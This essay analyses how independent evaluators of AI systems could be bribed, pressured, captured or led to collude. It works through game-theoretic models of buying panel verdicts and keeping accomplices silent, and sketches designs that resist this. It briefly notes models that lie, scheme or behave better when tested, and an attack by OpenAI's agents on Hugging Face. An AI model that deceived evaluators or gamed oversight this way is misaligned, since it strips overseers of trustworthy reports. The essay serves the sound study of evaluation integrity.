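# Resisting collusion and corruption among third-party AI evaluators

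## Who evaluates AI systems from outside, and how they can be corrupted

A third-party AI evaluator is a person or organisation, separate from the company that develops an AI system, that tests the system or checks the developer's claims about its safety. The developer can point to this outside opinion when it releases the system, and governments, customers and the public can form a view without taking the developer's word for it. This depends on evaluators reporting what they found. They may fail to do so through an honest mistake, or because someone paid them, threatened them or came to a secret understanding with them. A developer that can corrupt one evaluator in these ways may be able to corrupt several at once.

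### What evaluators do, and who they are

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that in most evaluations, researchers put questions or scenarios to an AI system and analyse its responses. Some tests measure capability, such as whether a model can hack into a network or help someone build a biological weapon. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. Evaluators also examine developers' safety procedures. If tests show that a model is good at hacking, its developer may make it refuse hacking requests from the general public. If they show that it lies, the developer may disclose this or postpone the release.

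The field is small. NPR quotes one estimate of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California nonprofit, does much of its work on developers' own risk assessments. For example, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw "chains of thought" that a model writes before it answers. METR sent each company a private report, then wrote the public version after the companies approved which confidential facts could appear.

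Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Its *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. Transluce, another nonprofit, studies how AI systems behave and how well existing tests capture that behavior.

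Governments have their own evaluation institutes. The British and American institutes ran their first joint test on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The results, which came out in November 2024, showed that "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) could draw out answers the safeguards should have blocked, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. Large consultancies, Accenture first among them, have entered the field more recently.

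### Why others rely on their verdicts

The people who know most about an AI system work for the company that wants to sell it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this a structural conflict of interest, in which safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Outsiders don't have this conflict, but they usually see only the public product. Developers can't solve the problem by publishing everything, because some of the detail would help criminals or competitors and much of it would mean little to untrained readers. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that independent experts examine the confidential material and publish conclusions that investors, insurers, customers and lawmakers can rely on.

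Developers give similar reasons. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside assessments of deception, offensive hacking and laboratory planning, among other things, to supplement its own. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot make all of its safety work public.

Readers need the evaluator because they cannot see the evidence themselves, so they also cannot tell whether its verdict is true.

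### The position in late 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent observers evaluate the company's most powerful models from inside, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised similar access. These embedded evaluators work within the developer and see some or most of what its employees see. Six days later Anthropic picked Accenture for this role, as AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported. At the end of the month executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The Accord is voluntary, and NPR found no law that requires such evaluations; the European Union's AI Act only recommends them.

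The first agreements followed within weeks. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

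OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models. Safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the terms fell well short of Altman's promise, because no assessor could read the company's internal messages and access to staff was restricted. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the company had not kept Altman's commitment.

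### Bribes, pressure, capture and collusion

A bribe is anything of value that someone gives an evaluator in return for changing, softening or withholding a finding. It can be money, a job, shares or early access to the next model. For example, a developer would be bribing the head of a testing team by offering them a senior post, to start after the launch, if the team's report leaves out one failed test on biological weapons.

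Someone can also pressure an evaluator to change a finding by threatening a loss. A manager at the developer might tell an evaluator that its access will end next month unless the word "dangerous" is removed from the summary. Hard bargaining over confidentiality is different. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Such terms can leave an evaluator exposed to pressure later, but demanding confidentiality counts as pressure here only when somebody uses a threat to change a finding.

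Capture is a lasting tilt towards the developer's interests. It can happen without any offer or threat, and the people affected may not notice it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work by the researcher Meredith Whittaker to explain that evaluators who depend on a company's computers and models have a reason to avoid findings that might jeopardise their future access, even if no one censors them. METR has acknowledged an incentive of this sort, writing in one of its reports that its access to AI companies' models and products encourages "a cordial relationship". In a hypothetical case, after three years of free computing power and friendly meetings, an evaluator might give the developer the benefit of every doubt and move worrying results to an appendix when it would once have opened the report with them.

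Collusion is a secret agreement to misreport. An evaluator can collude with a developer, for example by sharing the test questions in advance so that the developer can train the model to pass, then reporting the result as if the model had not seen them. Evaluators can also collude with each other without the developer. Two firms that both skipped an expensive month of testing might agree to publish matching results, since a comparison with honest work would expose either of them. Accepting a bribe usually amounts to collusion with the developer, but these two firms took no bribe, so checking only for payments from developers would miss them.

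All of these cases are hypothetical. NPR describes rushed deadlines, shared offices and close personal relationships between evaluators' and developers' staff, but reports no bribery. AFP notes that critics have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, and that METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. These critics are concerned about possible bias and do not allege that anyone paid for a verdict. Corruption of an AI evaluation panel is a foreseeable risk, given the incentives and what has happened in other fields, but none of the evaluators named above has been accused of it.

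### Honest error, and honest agreement

A wrong verdict does not show that anybody was corrupt. The science of evaluation is weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, told NPR that test results are hard to extend beyond the specific settings of the test, and other researchers worry that models behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Evaluators also have little time. SecureBio disclosed that it received four business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model, though OpenAI had agreed to five. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary, so an evaluator who misses something in four days has probably just run out of time.

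Corruption differs from error in what the evaluator knew and why the report came out as it did, and the report itself shows neither. A mistake that favours the developer is only weak evidence of corruption. Hurried testing mostly misses dangers and seldom reports dangers that do not exist, so honest errors will tend to favour the developer too.

Agreement between evaluators can mislead in a similar way, because teams that use the same benchmark share its blind spots. Adan and colleagues looked at the three published joint testing exercises of the ten-member international network of government AI institutes. They found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, while Kenya's contributed data annotation and later task design. Support from all ten members for such a report is much weaker evidence than ten separate tests.

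Shared tools may become a larger problem. Two teams that gave the same logs to the same AI model could overlook the same message without speaking to each other. When METR staff and a colleague from another nonprofit investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they rated as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". The quotation comes from *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose publisher has sued OpenAI.

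### Why a panel should be safer than one evaluator

A panel is two or more evaluators whose findings together produce a verdict, whether they sit as one committee or work separately. A panel can cover more fields than a single evaluator, since few organisations know both biology and computer security. Its members can also catch one another's failures.

Suppose three evaluators each have a 10% chance of missing a certain danger, and their misses are independent, meaning that one evaluator's miss makes another's no more likely. All three miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one time in a thousand. If any two of the three can clear the system, the chance that the danger gets through is 2.8%, which is still much lower than the 10% for a single evaluator.

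If there is also a 5% chance that the developer has bought the whole panel, the chance that all three evaluators fail to report the danger rises from 0.1% to about 5.1%. Hiring seven more would lower that only to about 5% if the developer could buy all ten as easily as three, because extra evaluators protect only against failures that affect them separately.

The case for a panel assumes that at least one member will be honest and competent, even if the others are not. That member also needs to have seen the relevant evidence, and to be either able to block clearance with a vote or free to tell somebody outside.

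The members also have to examine the same thing. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, and METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Apollo's and METR's subjects partly overlap, but the four will mostly examine different things, so the other three might not contradict a false report from one of them.

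### What the AI Assurance Levels can detect

Brundage and colleagues grade audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much the auditors verify for themselves rather than take on trust from the company. The first three columns below summarise their definitions, and the last adds what each level would mean for collusion.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect in the company | What it means for collusion |
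|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal information | Some errors; fraud is likely to slip through | Almost nothing. A softened report looks like a report by someone who found little |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; internal documents, staff interviews, repeats of some of the company's own tests | More errors, across more of the company; fraud may still slip through | Repeating a test can expose a false result, if the people repeating it are honest |
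| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, authority to examine any area of concern | Subtle errors and some deliberate deception | Honest auditors could look into the developer's dealings with other evaluators, but long engagements give capture time to develop |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification of systems, hardware and governance | Active attempts to deceive | A developer would struggle to fool an honest auditor. Auditors who join the deception remain a problem |

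The scale mainly addresses companies that deceive their auditors. More access does not prevent collusion, in which the auditors and the company deceive everyone else. It could even make the problem worse, because readers will give more credit to a clean report from a team that spent years inside the developer than to one from a team that had a few weeks. AAL-3 calls for a lead auditor with many subcontractors, but having many auditors helps only if at least one of them stays honest and can be heard.

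Alongside the levels, Brundage and colleagues propose defences against corrupt auditors: mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms. In January 2026, they judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than to any higher level, and at AAL-2 even an honest auditor may miss a company's fraud.

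## What it costs to buy a panel's verdict

A developer that wants a false verdict from a panel rarely has to corrupt every evaluator on it. The number it must corrupt depends on the panel's size and on how many members must agree before the panel clears a system. The price depends on factors such as whether each member's vote changes the outcome and whether anyone else is bidding. The evidence in this section is economic theory, and the probabilities and sums of money are hypothetical.

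### Five evaluators with a common weakness

Suppose that each of five evaluators has a 20% chance of being corrupt, which here means voting to clear a system whatever the tests found. If one member's corruption makes another's no more likely, the chance that at least three of the five are corrupt is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

The terms give the probabilities that exactly three, exactly four and all five members are corrupt, and the multipliers 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to pick three or four members from five. So a panel that decides by majority has a corrupt majority 5.8% of the time, compared with a 20% chance that a lone evaluator is corrupt. The chance that all five members are corrupt is 0.03%.

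Now suppose the five share a weakness, such as needing the developer's permission to use its models or drawing their salaries from one donor. In one launch out of ten, somebody exploits this and corrupts all five. In the other nine, each member has an independent one-in-nine chance of being corrupt, so each member's overall risk is still 20% (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2). The chance of a corrupt majority nearly doubles, to 11%, and the chance that all five are corrupt rises from 0.03% to 10%.

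An investigator who vetted the members one at a time would find the same 20% risk of corruption on both panels. Going from five members to nine would cut the chance of a corrupt majority to 2% on the independent panel but leave it above 10% on the other. Whoever appoints a panel would therefore do better to find out what its members have in common than to add more members.

Honest mistakes make all of these figures worse. Suppose each of five independent evaluators has a 20% chance of being corrupt, and honest ones miss a danger 10% of the time. Each evaluator then fails to object with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%, and a majority clears the dangerous system 13.8% of the time. Two corrupt members can now form a majority with one honest member who missed the danger, perhaps because they ran out of time.

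### The price of unanimity

A panel can require more than a majority to approve a system. The table shows the effects of stricter rules on a five-member panel. Its last column assumes that all five members are honest and that each wrongly objects to a sound system 5% of the time.

| Votes needed to clear | Enough corrupt members to clear, if independent | Enough corrupt members to clear, with the common weakness | Sound systems blocked by honest error |
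|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 10.1% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 22.6% |

Under unanimity the panel would block about 23% of sound systems, since all five members avoid a false alarm only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the time. Developers would complain, with some reason, and members might learn to withhold weaker objections, which would undo much of the rule's benefit. False alarms would do less harm if an objection led to another week of testing instead of a final refusal. Requiring four votes out of five gives most of the protection with about a tenth of the false alarms, but only if the members are independent. When they share a weakness, even unanimity lowers the risk by only one percentage point.

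Unanimity also gives every member a veto. A competitor who wanted to delay the launch would need to corrupt only one of them.

### How a panel can cost less than one evaluator

These percentages are based on a fixed rate of corruption among evaluators, but a developer can choose whom to approach and what to promise. Dal Bó (2007), in *Bribing Voters*, found that on certain terms, bribing a whole committee can cost less than bribing any one of its members.

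An earlier full version of the paper, Dal Bó (2004), begins with three neighbours who own a green space together. A builder offers a very low price for it and plans to crowd it with houses. All three would hate this, and two votes are enough to sell. The builder promises each neighbour a penny for a yes vote, plus full compensation for the loss of the green if that vote is pivotal, meaning it changes the result. All three vote yes, and the builder pays almost nothing.

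The same offer could work on three AI evaluators who decide by majority. Suppose each would suffer a loss worth $1 million if the panel cleared a dangerous system, because they fear the harm it would do. The developer promises each of them $100 for a vote to clear, and a further $1 million if that vote is pivotal. Each evaluator then faces these outcomes:

| How the other two vote | If this member objects | If this member votes to clear |
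|---|---|---|
| Both object | System blocked: $0 | System blocked: +$100 |
| One objects, one clears | System blocked: $0 | System cleared: −$1,000,000 + $1,000,000 + $100 = +$100 |
| Both clear | System cleared: −$1,000,000 | System cleared: −$1,000,000 + $100 |

Voting to clear leaves the member $100 better off in every row, so all three vote to clear. Any two votes would have been enough, so no vote was pivotal and the developer owes $300 in total. Each evaluator has lost $1 million and gained $100. A lone evaluator's vote is always pivotal, so one with the same concerns would have wanted more than $1 million.

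This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each member does better by giving in, whatever the others do, but all of them would be better off if they all held out. Even if they see this and promise each other to object, each still gains $100 by breaking the promise.

The developer doesn't need to approach every member. On a panel of five, it could leave out one who is known to be stubborn and make its offer to the other four. Those four would vote to clear, none of them would be pivotal, and the fifth would be the lone dissenter. Dal Bó shows that the scheme can produce anything from one vote more than a bare majority up to unanimity, so the pattern of votes does not reveal the bribery.

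The scheme assumes that members care about the panel's verdict but not about their own vote as such, and that they believe the developer's promises even though no court would enforce them. The developer must also be able to verify how everyone voted, since otherwise it could not tell which votes were pivotal. Finally, the scheme assumes that members have no binding contracts with each other and that nobody else is making offers.

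AI developers are well placed on some of these points. They often see findings before the public does, as when METR sent each company a private report before it wrote the public one. They also deal with the same few evaluators from one launch to the next, and Dal Bó suggests that a company in this position would want a reputation for keeping its promises. The large promise could be something other than cash, such as three years of guaranteed contracts for any evaluator whose report decides the outcome and who loses other clients over it.

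But AI evaluators mostly publish separate reports under their own names and do not vote together, so it is often unclear whose finding is pivotal. The result would apply more directly to a future board that clears systems by majority vote. It is also a mathematical result, so it shows what a buyer could do but not how often buyers do it. Dal Bó offers it as a possible reason why some interest groups get much more from politicians than they spend, citing American data in which the benefits were about 10,000 times the spending. Those data would look the same if the spending had not bought the benefits.

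### What drives the price back up

Requiring a unanimous vote to clear defeats the scheme, because the outcome depends on every member's vote. Bribing five members who each stand to lose $1 million would then cost $5 million.

The price also rises if the developer can pay only for a member's vote or only for the final verdict, as when votes are secret. To be sure of winning, it must then fully compensate a majority, which costs $3 million for a panel of five. A developer willing to risk losing could spend much less. If each member believes the others have already given in, and so thinks their own vote changes nothing, $100 may be enough. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* connects this with the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who, judging by a witness's testimony, tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the others. In the paper's model, bribing more members makes each one less likely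 to cast the deciding vote, so each accepts a smaller bribe. A member who is told that everyone else has agreed should suspect that the others are being told the same thing.

Members are harder to bribe if they care how they themselves vote, whatever the panel decides. They may have a guilty conscience, or fear for their reputation if a false report comes to light. Let *θ* be each member's loss from a bad verdict and *c* the personal loss from voting for it. If *M* votes out of *N* can clear a system, Dal Bó finds that the buyer must pay the smaller of *M*(*θ* + *c*) and *Nc*. The buyer pays the first amount to buy just enough votes at full price, or the second to offer every member a pivotal bribe, which has to cover only the personal loss.

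With *θ* at $1 million and *c* at $100,000, bribing a five-member panel that decides by majority costs $500,000. Doubling the members' fear of the bad outcome would not raise that price. If *c* rises to $2 million, for example because each member has to sign a separate public finding, the price rises to $9 million. Shared concern about AI risk therefore protects a panel less than one might hope, and less than personal responsibility does.

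A few members who cannot be bribed also raise the price of bribing the others. If two of five members will always object to a dangerous system, a majority to clear it needs all three of the others, so each of them is pivotal and must be paid the full price. If only one is incorruptible, requiring four votes to clear the system has the same effect. Appointing bodies therefore have a reason to base the decision rule on how many members they would trust to refuse any offer, although they may not know which members those are.

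Dal Bó also considers a panel that can switch to unanimity after the offers have arrived. If all five members must agree to switch, the developer can prevent it by fully compensating one of them, for $1 million. If any one member can force the switch, the developer has to compensate all five. This is close to giving every member a permanent veto, and Dal Bó accepts that most real committees could not work that way. Members could instead sign contracts that penalise anyone who votes to clear, but they would need enough money to pay the penalties and a way to enforce them. An AI panel would also have to avoid penalising votes to clear systems that are sound.

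### When somebody else is bidding

Pivotal bribes are cheap partly because nobody makes the members a better offer. In *Buying Supermajorities*, Groseclose and Snyder (1996) found that when a vote buyer has a rival who gets the last chance to break up the winning side, buying more than a bare majority is often cheaper than buying just enough votes.

Suppose a developer wants three votes out of five, and a competitor has $3 million to spend on stopping it. For simplicity, assume the members don't care about the verdict and side with whoever pays them more.

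- If the developer buys three members, the competitor has to win back only one of them. The developer must pay each of the three $3 million to prevent this, or $9 million in total.
- If it buys four, the competitor has to win back two. Paying each member $1.5 million makes that too expensive, and the total is $6 million.
- If it buys all five, the competitor has to win back three. The developer can pay each member $1 million, or $5 million in total.

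Buying the whole panel costs little more than half as much as buying a bare majority. But if members dislike clearing the system and each needs another $2 million to overcome that reluctance, the totals for three, four and five members become $15 million, $14 million and $15 million, so buying four is cheapest.

In *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, Banks (2000) worked out how the best number of votes to buy varies with the members' preferences, and found an error in the original account of when a bare majority is cheapest. In *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, Groseclose and Snyder (2000) accepted the correction and repaired their result with an extra assumption. The arithmetic above does not depend on the disputed point.

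In Dal Bó's model, a lone buyer spends almost nothing, but a buyer whose rival bids last may have to spend more than the rival's whole budget. Either buyer may win a large majority, so even a 5–0 vote does not rule out bribery. The rival could also be a government that rewards panel members for exposing bribes, and its offer still stands after the developer has paid.

### How large a reward honesty needs

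A natural response to bribery is to pay evaluators for honestly reporting bad news. The standard economic model for this comes from *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985, published as a journal article in 1986). The model has three parties. A principal owns an enterprise but cannot see how it runs. An agent does the work and knows more than the principal. A supervisor checks the agent and reports to the principal, but may secretly agree with the agent to hide what the check found. In AI evaluation, the principal is the public or a government, the agent is the developer and the supervisor is the evaluator.

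In a simple form of the model, the evaluator has sometimes found solid evidence and sometimes nothing. It can hide evidence but cannot forge it. Suppose the developer gains an amount *G* if the evaluator suppresses a finding. It will pay up to *G* for this, but part of the payment goes on hiding it, for example on intermediaries or on a sham consulting job that wastes the evaluator's time. If *k* is the share of the payment that survives, the best bribe is worth *kG* to the evaluator. An evaluator who cares only about money will therefore report honestly if

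reward for honesty ≥ *k* × *G*

If hiding costs nothing, *k* is 1 and the reward must match the developer's entire gain. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, call this a "bounty-hunter" scheme, because the auditor keeps everything the audit recovers. They add that the reward should not exceed the agent's loss, because the agent and auditor could then arrange for the auditor to "discover" something and share the difference.

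In a hypothetical launch, a new model would earn its developer $10 million in profit a day. An evaluator has found a fault that would delay the release by 90 days, and the developer cannot recover the lost profit later, so suppressing the finding is worth $900 million to the developer. If hiding the bribe is so costly that only 30 cents of each dollar reach the evaluator, *k* is 0.3, and the reward for honesty would have to be 0.3 × $900 million, or $270 million.

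An evaluation organisation with 50 staff on $300,000 each has a payroll of $15 million, so the reward for this one report would have to equal 18 years of salaries. Even if the developer recovered 90% of the profit after the delay, the reward would have to be $27 million. A government or charity is unlikely to pay that for every serious fault, and such sums would tempt evaluators to exaggerate the faults they found. Making bribes harder to hide would not be enough on its own, because hiding would have to use up about 99.9% of the bribe to bring the required reward in the original case down to $1 million.

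The developer's gain is easier to change. If the evaluator finds the same fault early in development, when fixing it delays the launch by only a week, the gain falls to $70 million and the reward to $21 million. That is still a lot of money, so the remaining protection has to come from evaluators' consciences, their reputations and the risk of punishment. The model leaves out conscience, and many people would refuse a bribe of any size. The $270 million is therefore the reward needed to keep an evaluator honest who cares only about money.

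Harsher penalties on the developer can make matters worse. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) found that punishing an audited manager more heavily raises the bribe the manager may offer the auditor. If the law added a $1 billion fine for the fault in this example, suppression would be worth $1.9 billion and the honest reward would rise to $570 million. This applies to penalties for what the evaluator might reveal, but not to penalties for the bribery itself, which a developer still risks when it buys silence.

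The principal also has to reward evaluators who would have been honest without payment, because nobody can tell in advance who they are. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) treats this as a real cost, which the principal has to weigh against the deterrence it would lose by allowing some collusion. A company might sensibly accept a little cheating on travel expenses for this reason. Accepting collusion in AI safety is harder to defend, because most of the people a false verdict would harm have no part in the decision.

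Some bribes pay an evaluator not to look for evidence, rather than to hide what it has found. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to include such bribes and finds that the principal can ignore them under some conditions, in particular when checking is cheap and likely to turn something up. Expensive AI tests with uncertain results may not meet those conditions. An evaluator that skips a costly test of whether a model hides its abilities can truthfully write that it found no such behaviour, and a reward for reporting evidence will not help if the evaluator has avoided collecting any.

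### When a second auditor helps

A second auditor is most useful if it is honest. Kofman and Lawarree (1993) compare internal auditors, who cost nothing extra but can collude with the manager, with external auditors, who are expensive but are assumed not to collude. The company can rely on its internal auditors and send an external one at random. But the assumption that external auditors are honest is in doubt when a developer can corrupt third-party evaluators. In Khalil and Lawarree's (2006) model, where the principal cannot commit in advance to an audit, an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be useless, even with very stiff sanctions on fraud.

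In their 1996 model of the prisoner's dilemma, Kofman and Lawarrée let both auditors take bribes. The principal sends them at the same time, and both find the same evidence. If their reports agree, neither gets a reward or a penalty. If one reports the problem and the other hides it, the truthful one can produce the evidence and gets a reward, while the liar gets a penalty. The agent has to bribe both, so it can offer each at most half of its gain. If the reward and the penalty are each worth more than that, both auditors do best to tell the truth. Since the principal pays the reward only when the reports differ, it pays no reward if the scheme works.

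Pivotal bribes trap committee members in a prisoner's dilemma, and here the principal uses the same kind of dilemma against the briber. One honest member may lose a majority vote, but when two auditors hold the same hard evidence, one honest report exposes a false one, so the developer has to bribe both. Adding auditors helps because the developer must divide its money among them. In the hypothetical launch, where 30% of each bribe survives, two auditors could each receive up to $135 million in value, and ten could each receive up to $27 million. As before, this works only if the auditors examine the same thing and an honest one can be heard.

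If the reward is smaller than the bribe, both auditors lying becomes a stable outcome, because each expects the other to lie and neither can gain by telling the truth. The public then receives two matching false reports, which look more convincing than one. Even $27 million is nearly two years' payroll for the organisation described above, so fines and lost business might not outweigh it, though prison might for an individual.

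Kofman and Lawarrée mention two further weaknesses. The auditors must not communicate, and collusion becomes more likely if they meet repeatedly. Kofman and Lawarrée consider it reasonable to assume no communication when the principal can draw on a very large pool of auditors, but AI has only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, and several of them work with the same developers.

Sending two auditors to every job is expensive, so the paper also examines whether an occasional second audit would be enough. One auditor visits, and after a clean report the principal sometimes sends another. If the principal never tells the auditors who went first, it cannot rule out an outcome in which both take bribes. A harsher penalty does not help, because their reports agree and neither auditor is ever penalized. Always telling the second auditor that they are second also fails. That auditor knows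 the first report was false and could collect the reward for exposing it, but the developer can afford a bribe that matches the reward.

The solution is to tell the later auditor only some of the time, without letting the developer know when. Only an uninformed auditor might accept a bribe smaller than the reward, but the developer cannot tell which kind it faces. Always paying the higher price would use up its gain. If it offers less, it risks meeting an informed auditor who reports it, and the earlier auditor then faces a real chance of punishment.

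The required sums are still very large when a single verdict is worth so much. If the principal repeats half of the audits that come back clean, and informs half of the later auditors, the reward must exceed 80% of the developer's gain under the paper's formulas. With the reward at 85%, the penalty must be worth more than 2.15 times the gain. For the $900 million launch, if none of the bribe's value is lost in hiding it, the reward would be $765 million and the penalty would be worth over $1.9 billion. Occasional repeats have a better chance of deterring bribery when a false report saves the developer a day or two than when it saves three months.

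## Why people who shared in a bribe keep silent

In the pivotal-bribe scheme, three evaluators each accepted $100 and cleared a system whose release cost each of them the equivalent of $1 million. All three have good reason to be angry with the developer, and any of them could go to a regulator or a newspaper, but whoever does so will have to explain why they took the bribe.

Each member of a panel that shared a bribe has done something punishable, so none of them can expose the others without exposing themselves. This shared complicity can keep a panel quiet for years, and it works even on people who regret what they did.

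### The choice facing someone who knows

Suppose a panel member knows that a developer bought the verdict. If she reports it, she gains *v*, the value she places on the truth coming out, and *w*, any reward for reporting. She also suffers retaliation *r*, such as a lost contract or a lawsuit. If she took part in the scheme, she also bears a share *λ* of the penalty *F*. This share is 1 if confessing earns no discount and 0 if it earns full immunity.

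If she stays silent, she keeps *b*, whatever her silence still earns. But there is a chance *q* that somebody else exposes the scheme, and then she pays the whole of *F*. She does better by reporting if *v* + *w* − *λF* − *r* is greater than *b* − *qF*, which rearranges to

*v* + *w* + (*q* − *λ*)*F* > *b* + *r*

The table applies this to two members, one who took nothing and one who took a share, using hypothetical sums in thousands of dollars. Both value the truth at 120, expect retaliation worth 100 and would get no reward. The member who took a share faces a penalty of 200, still earns 50 from silence, and has a 10% chance of being exposed by someone else.

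| | Clean member | Member who took a share |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the truth and reward, *v* + *w* | 120 | 120 |
| Effect of the penalty, (*q* − *λ*)*F* | 0 | (0.1 − 1) × 200 = −180 |
| Left side of the condition | 120 | −60 |
| Right side, *b* + *r* | 0 + 100 = 100 | 50 + 100 = 150 |
| Decision | Reports | Stays silent |

Reporting would leave the clean member $20,000 better off and the member who shared in the bribe $210,000 worse off, although both care equally about the truth. Most of the difference comes from the penalty, and only $50,000 of it is money she would give up by reporting. Even a small gift can therefore keep someone silent if accepting it was punishable. If she had nothing more to gain from silence, a penalty of about $22,000 would still be enough to stop her reporting.

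A briber therefore wants everyone who might learn of the scheme to accept something. Leaving out the one stubborn member of a panel of five may be the cheapest way to win a vote, but that member has nothing to confess, so she is the most likely to report the others if she finds out what they did. Each member who accepts something also makes silence safer for the rest, because there is one fewer person who might expose them, which lowers *q*.

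Harsher penalties can deter people from taking a bribe, but they make those who took one less willing to confess whenever *λ* is larger than *q*, meaning that a confessor bears more of the penalty than a silent member expects to pay. If *F* doubles to $400,000, the penalty term in the table goes from −180 to −360. Better detection would help, but in this example even a 90% chance that somebody else exposes the scheme raises the left side only to 100, still short of 150. Leniency works by lowering *λ*, because it reduces or waives the punishment for the first participant to report.

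### Small favours, equal shares and loyalty

An honest evaluator who is offered a large bribe can report it, so it is safer for a developer to begin with something that looks harmless. In a hypothetical case, a developer flies all five members of a panel to a conference and pays for a weekend by the sea afterwards. The panel's rules require members to disclose gifts, but nobody mentions the weekend. A few months later, each member gets a well-paid day of consulting. By the time the developer asks them to move a failed test to an appendix, every member has broken a rule and has seen the other four break it. If one of them reports the developer, the others no longer have a reason to protect her, and they have photographs showing that she was there for the weekend too.

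Equal shares may also prevent quarrels, since a member who received a tenth of what a colleague got might feel cheated. In the reporting condition, though, the size of the share matters little. A member in the table who received nothing for staying silent would still lose $160,000 by reporting. The case for equal shares therefore depends on how people feel about them.

Loyalty matters too. *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness* points out that partners in a corrupt deal have to trust each other to return favours and not to go to the authorities. It describes a bribery game in which some participants kept the same partner throughout and others met a new one every round. Those with changing partners bribed less, arguably because they had less chance to build trust. So a person who is loyal to colleagues may also be a reliable accomplice.

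### Lying together in the laboratory

In *The collaborative roots of corruption* (2015), Weisel and Shalvi tested whether people lie more readily together than alone. They ran several versions of a dice game in Germany, with 20 pairs of participants in each. In the main version, player A rolled a die in private and entered the result. Player B saw the number A had entered, then did the same with another die. If the entered numbers matched, each player earned that number in euros, and otherwise neither earned anything. Each pair played 20 rounds, and nobody could check the rolls.

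Honest pairs would match in 16.7% of rounds on average, but these pairs reported a match in 81.5%. Half of the B players claimed to have matched A's number in all 20 rounds, which is practically impossible with honest reporting. When 36 other people played both roles by themselves, they reported a match in 55% of rounds.

Some players seem to have used their reports to negotiate. In one pair, both players reported a 4 in each of the first five rounds. A then reported another 4, but B gave up that round's money by reporting a 6, arguably to suggest a more profitable lie. Players also followed each other's lead. All five B players whose partner reported a 6 every time matched their partner every time, compared with five of the other 15 B players.

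In another version, B received €1 a round regardless of the result, so only A could profit from a match. B players still reported matches in about 41% of rounds, well over twice the honest rate. This is the experiment's most direct evidence of loyalty, because these players gained nothing by lying. But the rate was only half that in the main version, so sharing the profit also mattered.

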